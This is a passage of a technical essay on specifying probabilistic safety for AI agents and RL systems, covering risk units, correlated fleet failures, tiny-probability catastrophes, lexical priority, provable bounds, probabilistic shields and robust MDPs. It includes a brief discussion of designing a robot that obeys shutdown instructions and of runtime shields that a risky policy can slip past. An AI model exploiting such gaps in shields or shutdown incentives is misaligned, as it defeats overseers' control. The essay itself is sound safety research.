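Each of these numbers needs a unit of exposure, the amount of activity it covers. The file agent that always deletes directly has a loss probability of 10⁻⁵ per call and about 10⁻³ per task, and in a million tasks it will destroy about 1,000 databases. All three figures describe the same behaviour, though the last sounds much worse.

At that scale, a limit on the chance of any loss at all is close to useless. For a 99% chance of getting through a million tasks without a loss, the agent would need a loss probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ per call, a hundred thousand times lower than its current one. A limit on the expected number of losses, say ten per million tasks, is still usable.

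Published thresholds are hard to compare for the same reason. He and colleagues cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable, but it is unclear from this unit how much driving the rate covers. Their figure for robots that handle objects, 10⁻⁴ per item, allows a robot that moves 1,000 items an hour to fail once every ten hours. Per hour, that is a hundred million times the rate they cite for aircraft. The higher rate is acceptable because dropping a parcel does much less harm than crashing a plane, so the choice of threshold reflects severity even though the formula leaves it out.

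Multiplying the probability of loss per task by the number of tasks gives the expected number of losses, but not how they cluster. If losses are independent across the million tasks, the total will almost always lie between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose that all the agents run the same model, which has a 0.001 probability of containing a flaw that makes it destroy every database it touches. Without the flaw, it is harmless. The probability of loss per task is still 0.001 and the expected number of losses is still 1,000, but there is a 0.999 probability of losing no databases and a 0.001 probability of losing all million.

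This is the choice between X and Y again. A limit on the chance of any loss favours the shared flaw, which has a 0.1% chance of causing one, while independent failures are almost certain to. CVaR at the 1% level favours independent failures, because it is about 1,080 losses for them and 100,000 for the shared flaw. Real fleets probably fall between the two cases, but copies of one model share their flaws. *Science of Safe AI* uses the example of cars, where one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet that makes the same unsafe choice.

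### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss under policy X rose from £1 million to £1 billion, the policy would still pass a 1% limit on the chance of a loss, and its value at risk would still be zero. Acerbi and Tasche list this insensitivity to the size of the loss among the main faults of value at risk.

Expected harm has the opposite problem, because a very unlikely catastrophe can dominate it. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe that the assessors value at £10¹⁵, several times the world's annual output. Its expected harm is £1 million, a thousand times that of X or Y, and all of it comes from a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the true chance is one in a trillion, the expected harm drops to £1,000. Anyone who wants the policy approved or banned therefore only has to argue for a lower or higher estimate of that probability. CVaR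 doesn't help, because at the 1% level it is exactly 100 times the expected harm whenever harm occurs in at most 1% of cases, so it depends on the same guess.

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative to expected value has an unpleasant feature in such cases too. Their argument concerns gains. Suppose someone exchanges a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of a vastly larger one, then keeps exchanging the current gamble for another with a vastly larger prize and 99.9% of the previous chance. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 0.005%.

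Suppose "better than" is transitive, so that an option which beats a second one also beats everything that the second one beats. Someone who accepts every exchange then has to prefer the final gamble to the certain benefit. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this preference reckless. A theory is timid if it implies that we should refuse one of the exchanges to avoid a tiny increase in risk, however large the new prize. The only other way to avoid recklessness is to deny transitivity.

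A version of the same choice arises in defining safety. If harm has no upper limit, using expected harm is reckless, because a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any certain benefit, however improbable the disaster is. Capping harm at, say, £1 billion makes the definition timid. A £1 trillion disaster then counts the same as a £1 billion one, so the definition ranks a risk of the larger disaster as better than a very slightly higher risk of the smaller one. Treating very small probabilities as zero is also timid, because a slight reduction in a disaster's probability at the cut-off means it no longer counts, however bad it is.

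I do not expect a formula to settle this. A specification can at least limit catastrophes separately instead of including them in the average, so that people can see which guesses the verdict depends on.

### Infinite penalties and lexical priority

Some people want to go further and refuse to accept certain harms in exchange for any amount of usefulness. The crude way to do this is to give the forbidden outcome an infinite penalty. But any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the database scores as badly as one certain to destroy it. If every available action carries some risk, the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

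A finite penalty avoids this, but the agent will still risk the harm if it gains enough by doing so. Suppose a direct deletion is worth one unit more to the agent than archiving, and the chance of loss is 10⁻⁵. A penalty above 100,000 units then deters the deletion, but if the deletion becomes worth ten units more, the penalty has to exceed 1,000,000.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) encounter both problems in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* when they design a robot that obeys an instruction to shut down. They add a bonus for obeying to the value of the robot's tasks. The bonus has to exceed everything the robot could gain by disobeying, which grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus is always large enough, but then the robot cannot tell a better task from a worse one, because infinity plus five and infinity plus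 three are both infinite.

Their solution is lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order. Each option gets a list of scores, here one for obeying the instruction followed by one for the task. The robot compares task scores only if the obedience scores are equal. A higher task score therefore can't make up for disobedience, but the robot can still choose between tasks.

This works for shutdown because whether the robot obeys is a yes-or-no question. It works much less well when the first score is a probability of harm, because two options rarely have exactly the same probability, so the second score almost never matters. The file agent would halt forever rather than archive if archiving added a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a strict "do not kill" at the top of the list might forbid a robot to drive out for a coffee, since every drive has some chance of killing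 someone. Even for shutdown, they rely on safeguards outside the system, such as a qualified pilot who takes over from an autopilot.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one consideration absolute priority has three ways of dealing with risk, and that all three go wrong:

- Tolerate no risk. Almost every action has some chance of breaking almost any rule, so this is absurdly demanding.
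- Apply the rule only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule does no work.
- Set a threshold, and let usefulness decide only below it. Two actions can then each be permissible while doing both is not.

His example is the rule that a court must never knowingly punish an innocent person. Judges who demand certainty of guilt can convict nobody, but if they accept anything less, the system as a whole will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

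Constrained MDPs use a threshold. They rule out any policy that exceeds the limit, however high its reward, and rank the rest by reward alone. Under a 1% limit, an agent with a 0.99% probability of harm therefore ranks above one with zero probability if it is slightly more useful, so agents tend to take as much risk as the limit allows.

Huemer's objection to thresholds also applies here. Ten tasks of direct deletion just meet a 1% limit, and so does a second batch of ten, but together the two batches have a risk of about 1.98%. An engineer can answer by applying the limit to everything the agent does in a stated period. The second batch is then acceptable only if the first one didn't happen, and the contradiction disappears. I think this answer is right, but somebody has to choose the period and divide the allowance, perhaps among agents belonging to different companies.

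### The argument for provable probabilistic safety

Despite these difficulties, He and colleagues argue that a probability limit is the best thing to aim for, provided that somebody proves it. Their argument for what they call provable probabilistic safety rests on three claims:

1. For complex systems in complex surroundings, a proof of safety in every scenario is out of reach.
2. Testing alone gives too little assurance.
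3. A proved bound on the failure rate is as reliable as a proof of safety in every scenario, and almost as practical as testing in simulation.

A long record of failed attempts supports the claim about proof. He and his colleagues know of no self-driving car that anyone has shown to be free of crashes in real traffic, even after decades of work. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the models that cover them all treat far too many as dangerous. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), a thesis, likewise finds that provable guarantees are possible in structured settings but run into computational problems with high-dimensional robots and environments. Some participants in Alur's workshop added that systems built around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that they are less safe.

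Some researchers are more hopeful about proof. Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* describes a project that will test proof certificates at scale, with about £1.17 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A certificate is a mathematical object, such as an inductive invariant, that establishes a property once a computer has checked it. A neural network can propose one, and the proof doesn't depend on trusting the network. The researchers cite early results in areas from automatic control to hardware design, but they call the dimensionality of complex systems their biggest challenge. The early results justify further work, but they don't yet show that proof is practical for such systems.

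I find it a more convincing objection that the claim is about whole systems in open surroundings, while engineers can often prove something narrower. A shield requires a proof about a small model but none about the neural network behind it, and a fence around a warehouse robot removes most of the scenarios a proof would have to cover. For a car on a public road, the unconditional claim is false because another car can always hit it, so better proof methods would not help. The realistic alternative to a probability bound is therefore a proof under stated assumptions, such as the one Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offers, and the first claim does not rule that out.

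Simulators differ from the real world, and He and colleagues report that testing in them can severely underestimate risk. Real-world tests avoid this problem but are slow and expensive, and they put people in danger. Testing is even harder when failures are rare. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that standard testing can easily use most of its budget on uneventful runs.

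But how weak testing is depends on the threshold. Under a formula from He and colleagues, handling about 30,000 items without a failure would support their limit of 10⁻⁴ per item with 95% confidence, if future items resemble the tested ones. A robot that moves 1,000 items an hour could do this in 30 hours. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the same calculation requires about three billion hours without a failure. Testing alone may therefore be enough for the parcel robot, but not for the aircraft. A confidence bound from real trials is also a kind of probabilistic guarantee, so testing and provable probabilistic safety are less distinct than they would have to be for the argument to hold.

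The claim that a proved bound is both reliable and practical carries most of the weight. The bound does have one clear advantage, which is that developers can prove a loose one first and tighten it as the system improves, whereas a proof of safety in every scenario either succeeds or fails. He and colleagues propose to divide the scenarios in two. Formal methods would prove that no scenario in a region Ω is unsafe, and statistics would bound the failure rate outside it. For that second part, they prove that the rate is below the threshold θ if

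failure rate in sampled scenarios + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ.

Sampling error is the gap between the sampled failure rate and the simulator's true failure rate. System error comes from differences between the simulated and real machine, and environment error comes from differences between the simulated and real world.

The region Ω brings back some of the difficulty of proof, since formal methods still have to handle everything in it. If they can handle only a small region, the bound depends almost entirely on the statistics. The formula also codes every scenario as 0 or 1, so a scratched bumper and a fatal crash both count as one failure. He and colleagues say that their discussion extends to graded harm, but that extension also brings back the problem of tiny chances of enormous losses.

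Environment error is the most serious difficulty. Suppose the archive disk fills up and destroys the database in one task out of 1,000, but the simulator does not model full disks. The agent archives every file and never loses the database in a million simulated tasks. The sampled failure rate is zero, the sampling error is at most a few in a million, and the system error is also zero if the simulator reproduces the agent perfectly. The environment error therefore accounts for the whole risk of 10⁻³. An engineer can bound it only by knowing how often something happens that the simulator cannot produce.

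He and colleagues accept that this term is hard to bound. They suggest building the simulator with generative AI and learned world models, estimating the ratio between real and simulated probabilities, and using expert knowledge to improve the scenarios that matter most. But if the simulated probability is zero, there is no finite ratio to estimate, and experts can only correct omissions that somebody has thought of. *Science of Safe AI* likewise warns that probabilistic guarantees in general depend on assumed input distributions, are brittle when the distribution shifts, and may miss rare events. Without an independent bound on the environment error, the proof applies only to the simulator, not to the server.

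## Why allowing a small risk makes run-time enforcement harder

Suppose an engineer no longer has to worry about errors in the simulator and knows every transition probability exactly. A risk limit is still harder to enforce at run time than a ban on unsafe states. If an action can lead to several states, the violation probability after it is a weighted sum:

risk = P(s₁) × risk from s₁ + P(s₂) × risk from s₂ + …

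No term can be negative, so if the sum has to be zero, every state that can occur must have zero risk by itself. A classical shield can check each branch separately, because the agent's behaviour on one branch doesn't affect the verdict for another. Under a limit of 1%, however, a low risk on one branch allows a higher risk on another. Whether an action is acceptable can then depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

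### Comparing each action with the safest one

Early probabilistic shields judged each action separately anyway. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give every action a value v(a), which is the lowest violation probability that the agent can still achieve after taking it. If v* is the lowest value among the actions available in a state, their shield allows an action a when

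δ × v(a) ≤ v*.

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0 it allows everything, and at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If some action has no risk, as "archive first" does for the file agent, v* is zero and any δ above zero blocks every risky action. Heck and colleagues therefore also test an additive version, which uses the difference between an action's risk and v* instead of their ratio.

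A small example from Heck and colleagues shows how locally tolerable actions can add up to too much risk. Put in terms of the file agent, suppose that it has to move the database in three steps. In each of the first two steps it can use a careful method, which is harmless, or a quick one, which destroys the database with probability 0.1. The third step has only one method, and it also destroys the database with probability 0.1. The violation probability is then

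- 0.1 if the agent is careful twice
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if it is quick once
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 if it is quick twice.

With a risk limit of 0.2, the agent may use the quick method once but not twice. Yet in both steps the quick method has a value of 0.19 and the careful one a value of 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows the quick method both times. The value of 0.19 is correct only if the agent is careful from then on, which the shield doesn't enforce. Changing δ doesn't help, because any δ up to about 0.53 allows the quick method twice and any higher δ never allows it.

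Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability under their shield. They consider a stricter rule, which assumes the worst decisions follow each action and compares the resulting risk with a fixed threshold. This gives a guarantee but can leave the agent with no permitted action. If the limit in the example were 0.15, the rule would block both methods in the first step because the agent's risk could reach 0.19 even after a careful start, although an agent that is careful twice has a risk of only 0.1.

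Such a shield can still be useful without a guarantee. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on the arcade game Pac-Man, where it looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learning agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

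### The impossibility theorem

If the agent never randomises, a shield that records past actions could solve the three-step example by allowing the quick method once and then blocking it. But even a complete record is not always enough. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP on which no shield is both safe (it keeps every policy within ν) and maximally permissive (it never changes a policy that already meets the limit).

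Their example for ν = 0.5 can also be restated with the file agent. At the start, a fair coin toss sends the agent to the north server or the south server. On either server it can archive, which keeps the database, or wipe the disk, which is certain to destroy it. The five states are the start, the two servers, *kept* and *lost*. An agent that doesn't randomise has four possible policies.

| Policy | On north | On south | Violation probability | Meets ν = 0.5 |
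|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wipe | archive | archive | 0 | yes |
| Wipe north only | wipe | archive | 0.5 | yes |
| Wipe south only | archive | wipe | 0.5 | yes |
| Always wipe | wipe | wipe | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and the agent follows the policy of always wiping. The coin sends the agent to north, where it proposes to wipe. The shield either changes this choice or allows it.

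1. If the shield changes the choice, it also changes it for the policy that wipes north only. Both policies have the same history at this point and propose the same action, so the shield has no basis for treating them differently. But the policy that wipes north only meets the limit, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
2. If the shield leaves the choice alone, it must change the wipe on south, or the policy of always wiping would keep its violation probability of 1. By the same reasoning, it then also changes the choice of the policy that wipes south only. That policy meets the limit too, so again the shield is not maximally permissive.

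The proof extends to any other limit ν by adding outcomes that the agent cannot influence. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The agent goes to each server with probability x, the database is destroyed immediately with probability ν − x, and the task ends safely otherwise. Wiping one server now gives a violation probability of exactly ν, and wiping both gives ν + x. For a limit of 1%, these probabilities are 1% and 1.5%. The two cases of the proof are the same as before.

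The theorem assumes that the shield cannot access the policy. With access, an engineer could calculate the policy's total risk in advance and accept or reject it as a whole. But shields are attractive largely because they work with policies that nobody can read.

### Guessing what happens on the other branches

A shield that observes only one path therefore needs an assumption about how the agent would act elsewhere. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which calculates as if the agent would take the safest possible actions everywhere off the observed path, and a pessimistic shield, which calculates as if it would take the most dangerous ones.

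The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before choice k).

Here hₖ is the history up to the agent's k-th choice, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching that history. A choice may be random, for example a coin toss between two actions. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within a budget, which is the risk limit minus the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve. Once the budget is used up, the shield allows only the safest actions.

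In the three-step example, the limit is 0.2 and the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, so the budget is 0.1. Suppose that in the first step the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the quick and careful methods. If it uses the careful method afterwards, its risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

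The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and tracks how far the agent's choices have reduced it. This reduction, the incurred safety, has to reach 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before the shield allows anything but the safest actions. After the coin toss, the highest possible risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is therefore only 0.0405, so the shield imposes the careful method. Choosing the careful method outright would have reduced the highest possible risk by 0.081, to 0.19, and the shield would then have allowed the quick method in the second step.

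The pessimistic shield's caution is justified here, because an agent might toss the coin and then always use the quick method in the second step. Its violation probability would be 0.2305, above the limit, but the optimistic shield would not stop it. The incurred risk would be 0.0855 if the coin toss had selected the quick method and 0.09 if it had selected the careful one, both within the budget of 0.1. On each path, the calculation wrongly assumes that the agent would have been cautious on the other path.

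In the two-server example, the optimistic shield allows the policy of always wiping, which is certain to destroy the database. Wiping north adds 0.5 × 1 to the incurred risk, which just fits the budget of 0.5, and so does wiping south. The pessimistic shield never allows a wipe, even by an agent that would have wiped only one server.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is maximally permissive and the pessimistic one is safe. The optimistic shield also provides a weaker form of safety, in that the choices on the observed path always fit some policy that meets the limit, though the agent may be following a different one. The pessimistic shield is permissive in a weaker sense, because it interferes only if the choices so far fit some policy that exceeds the limit. With a limit of zero, both shields reduce to the classical one.

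### Saturated shields

A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It is safe, but allowing any other policy would make it unsafe. In the two-server example, one saturated shield allows wiping on north only and another on south only. There are also infinitely many between these two. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the agent to wipe with probability up to p on north and up to 1 − p on south, since the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

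None of these shields is more permissive than another, so someone has to decide where the risk is worth taking. The choice is easy if the north server holds urgent work and the south server doesn't, but the violation probabilities alone don't justify it.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They approach one gradually, using a log of choices that the agent has proposed. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through the log one choice at a time. They add a choice only if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters because adding one choice can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful choice later.

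The same method works online, while the agent is running, but only if the shield stays fixed during each run. Suppose it changed mid-run. If the coin sent the agent to north, the shield would add permission to wipe north, and if the coin sent it to south, permission to wipe south. Each enlarged shield would be safe by itself, but the agent would destroy the database either way.

### How the shields compare in experiments

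Heck and colleagues compare their shields with older ones on four simulated tasks: crossing a slippery grid with a pit, managing a device's power, and two drone deliveries. They run each task with a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent, and one that acts at random, each under three risk limits. The additive version of the early probabilistic shield exceeded the risk limit in 12 of the 36 combinations.

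The table gives their results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20%. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | Risk with no shield | Classical: risk, allowed | Additive: risk, allowed | Online: risk, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% |
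| Drone delivery | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Larger drone delivery | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

On the slippery grid, the greedy agent meets the risk limit without a shield, so an ideal shield would change nothing. The classical shield blocks 98% of the agent's choices, and the online shield blocks about 6%. In power management and the smaller drone delivery, the additive shield blocks nothing, even though the agent exceeds the limit. In the larger drone delivery, the additive shield results in less risk and blocks fewer choices than the online shield, but this result was not guaranteed.

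The online shield helps the random agent much less. In both drone tasks, it allows almost exactly the same share of that agent's choices as the classical shield does, probably because it adds permissions for particular histories, which an agent acting at random rarely repeats. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that ignore history and need less data. These matched or beat the history-based shields in power management, but in the larger drone delivery task they allowed no more than the classical shield.

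The shields use modest computing resources. Even the slowest handled about 700 queries a second, and none needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. Every calculation requires the exact transition probabilities, which is a more serious limitation, and the largest model has only about 87,000 states.

### Declaring the risk budget in advance

In May 2026, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues proved in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, under mild assumptions, their shield is both sound and optimal, meaning that every policy it admits is safe and it can admit every safe policy. This result and the impossibility theorem, published the same month, are both correct. They do not conflict because this shield receives more information from the agent.

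The idea comes from Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit ν. At each step it submits an action together with a budget v(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. If the transition probabilities are known and the current budget is y, the shield accepts the proposal when two conditions hold:

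- the average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most y
- no v(s′) is below the lowest violation probability achievable from s′.

An agent that randomises among actions must satisfy the first condition on average over those actions. Any unsafe state has a budget of 1 because the violation has already happened.

These conditions keep the violation probability within ν. The proof is by induction on n, where the risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so it cannot exceed the budget. With n + 1 steps left, the risk is the weighted average of the risks from the next states with n steps left. If none of those risks exceeds its state's budget, their average is at most the weighted average of the budgets, and so at most y. The bound therefore holds for every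 n, and also for a run with no time limit.

The shield can also allow any policy that meets the limit, if the agent declares the policy's actual risk from each next state as the budget for that state. The shield accepts these budgets because their weighted average is the policy's current risk, which is within the current budget, and none of them is below the lowest achievable risk.

In the two-server example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to declare budgets for north and south before the coin toss. Each server has a probability of one half, so the first condition is

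0.5 × v(north) + 0.5 × v(south) ≤ 0.5.

| Declared for north | Declared for south | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | wipe north, but only archive on south |
| 0 | 1 | only archive on north, but wipe south |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | wipe with probability up to one half on either server |

Always wiping would need a budget of 1 on both servers, which averages 1, so the shield rejects that declaration. The agent could instead declare 1 for north and 0 for south, but the shield would then block the wipe on south. An agent that wipes only south can declare 0 for north and 1 for south, and the shield allows its wipe. In the impossibility proof, these two policies had identical histories on south. The declarations make those histories different, so the proof no longer applies. This works even if the agent lies about its plans, because the shield enforces whatever the agent declared.

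A budget that only goes down as harm occurs would not work. If losing the database has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5, such a rule can never permit a wipe, even on one server. The budget must be able to rise from 0.5 to 1 on north in exchange for falling to 0 on south. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) makes the same point with an example in which the best policy takes a costly action half the time. Its expected cost meets the limit of 0.5, but one of its paths exceeds that limit. The paper's method, ProSh, applies risk budgets to expected cost and uses a learned estimate of future cost in place of a known model. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the paper shows that it preserves the best achievable reward only in deterministic environments.

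The main drawback of a risk budget is that the agent has to declare how it divides the budget. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to do this during training, but many existing agents output only actions. An engineer could attach a fixed rule that divides the budget for them, for example equally among the next states. The result would still be safe, but it would be an ordinary shield, and the impossibility theorem would apply to it. With equal budgets of 0.5 in the two-server example, the shield would interfere with an agent that always wipes north and never wipes south, although this agent meets the limit.

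Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets in their experiments. Their proof of optimality shows that good declarations exist, but not how to find them.

### What shields with a shorter view give up

Many shields avoid both the records and the declarations by assessing risk over only a limited stretch of the future. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows an action if the agent can follow it with choices that keep the risk over the next h steps below a threshold θ. They acknowledge that the shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows those closest in risk to the safest one.

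If a shield ignores past risk and applies the threshold to each decision separately, the total risk over a task can far exceed the threshold. Suppose that θ is 1% and that one of the file agent's actions destroys the database with probability 1%. The agent can always archive afterwards, so the action passes the test on every call. An agent that takes it on all 100 calls loses the database with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the shield never intervenes.

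*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a shield that reweights actions instead of blocking them. The shield multiplies the probability of each action under the agent's policy by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent chooses a risky action 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, and the risky action is safe with probability one half. After reweighting, the agent still chooses the risky action with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1), or about 82%, so the risk on that step falls only from 45% to 41%. However, the method needs no model of how the world changes, and it fits easily into standard training because the calculation is differentiable.

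One-step safety scores also miss delayed harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which may be safe at that moment but leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red. The paper applies the reweighting to options, behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next junction". An option's safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, so ten steps that are each 99% safe give about 90%. A learned critic estimates an option's safety from experience.

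In a simulated city, this method led to 87% fewer safety violations during training than the same learning algorithm choosing among options without a shield. Training the critic beforehand brought violations close to zero on the larger of the two maps. However, the method has no risk limit to enforce. Ascari and colleagues prove that an option's safety has a single well-defined value, but they don't prove that the agent's violation probability stays below any threshold. People also have to supply the options, and the score covers only the time until an option ends, so an option still counts as safe if it gets a car to a junction safely but too fast to make the next turn.

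## Worst case over models, probability within each model

Most shields that guarantee a risk limit need exact transition probabilities, and engineers seldom have them. They may still be able to name a set of models and be fairly sure that one of its members is right. A mixed definition of acceptable behaviour uses the set directly:

for every model M in the set U, Pr_M(the system reaches an unsafe state) ≤ ν.

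This definition takes the worst case over the models in U and uses a probability within each model. If U contains only one model, the definition is the ordinary risk limit.

At the other extreme, the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. U then contains every distribution over the possible next states for each state and action, and the distribution may change from one step to the next. Suppose the policy doesn't randomise. If some path leads to an unsafe state, U contains a model that puts almost all the probability on that path at every step, so the policy fails any limit below 1. If no path does, the violation probability is zero in every model. Whether the policy passes therefore depends only on the graph of possible transitions, so the definition is possibilistic.

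Policies that randomise are an exception, because the set of models covers uncertainty about the world, while the probabilities of the agent's own random choices are known. If the file agent deletes directly with probability 0.5% on one call and otherwise archives, its violation probability is at most 0.5% in any model. This policy meets a 1% limit even with the widest set, but it would violate a ban on reaching *lost*.

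### Robust and interval MDPs

A robust MDP has a set of distributions for each state and action, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks a distribution from the set, possibly based on the history so far. A policy is safe if its violation probability stays within the limit against every adversary.

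In an interval MDP, the set contains all distributions that keep each transition's probability between a lower and an upper bound. Brorholt and colleagues require the lower bound to be above zero for every transition that can occur, so all the models have the same graph. In their example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the acceptable limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

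Such a range usually comes from a calculation over several next states. Suppose the file agent has to move the database and can make a quick copy, which may leave the database lost, damaged or intact. A damaged database can be repaired half the time and is otherwise lost.

| Next state | Allowed probability | Risk from there | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost | 0.05–0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
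| damaged | 0.10–0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| intact | 0.60–0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

To find the worst case, the adversary assigns every state its lower bound, which totals 0.75, and then adds the remaining 0.25 to the riskiest states first. *Lost* gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound, and *damaged* gets the last 0.10. The risk is 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.30. Using the upper bounds for both bad states would give 0.35, but no allowed distribution reaches both, because the probability of *intact* must be at least 0.60. The best case is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.10.

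Suppose there is also a careful copy, which loses the database with a probability between 0.12 and 0.18 and otherwise leaves it intact. One step of robust value iteration updates the risk of the current state:

new risk = min over actions of (max over allowed distributions of Σ P(s′) × risk(s′)) = min(0.30, 0.18) = 0.18.

The full algorithm starts with a risk of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. It then repeats this update for every state until the risks converge to the lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee from each state.

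With a 20% limit, the robust shield allows only the careful copy. The optimistic shield allows both, and its risk estimate is lower for the quick copy (10%) than for the careful one (12%). Brorholt and colleagues consider optimistic shields because a robust shield can block the exploration that would narrow the intervals, but an agent that explores under an optimistic shield may exceed the limit while it learns.

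The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also carry over, but the shield now requires the worst-case average of the next budgets to be within the current budget. An agent with a budget of 0.20 could therefore make the quick copy one time in six, since 0.30/6 + 0.18 × 5/6 = 0.20.

Working state by state like this assumes that the adversary's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Sets with this property are called rectangular, and *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that in general no other sets are compatible with this kind of calculation. If the adversary's choices are in fact linked, enlarging the set to make it rectangular can overstate the worst-case risk but can't understate it. Suppose a background job runs tonight on either the north or the south server, never both, and a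 quick copy on the job's server loses the database with probability 0.15. An agent that makes a quick copy on each server has a 15% risk wherever the job is. But a rectangular set also includes the case where the job is on both servers, which raises the worst-case risk to 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%, so the agent would be rejected under a 20% limit that it actually meets.

A compensating advantage of rectangular sets is that nobody needs to know whether the unknown probabilities are fixed or drift over time. Suilen and colleagues recount a result by Iyengar that the best guaranteed reward is the same in both cases, and they cite a similar result for the probability of reaching a state in interval Markov chains. This holds for an agent that always deletes directly because the worst loss rate is the top of the interval on every call, so an adversary gains nothing by changing the rate between calls.

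### Why not use a single prior?

A Bayesian would assign probabilities to the models and average the violation probability across them. Suppose the file agent's loss rate per call is either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³, and the engineer gives the higher rate a probability of 5%. If the agent always deletes directly, the violation probability per task is about 0.01% in one model and 9.5% in the other. The average is about 0.49%, which meets a 1% limit, but the agent fails the mixed definition because its violation probability exceeds the limit in one model.

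As with the car's unknown mass, averaging is reasonable only if something supports the 5%, such as records showing that one server in twenty has the higher rate. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach well-founded probabilities. A common way to represent it is a credal set, a closed, convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members.

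Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard argument that such sets capture something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents a version with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each bet below pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
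| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

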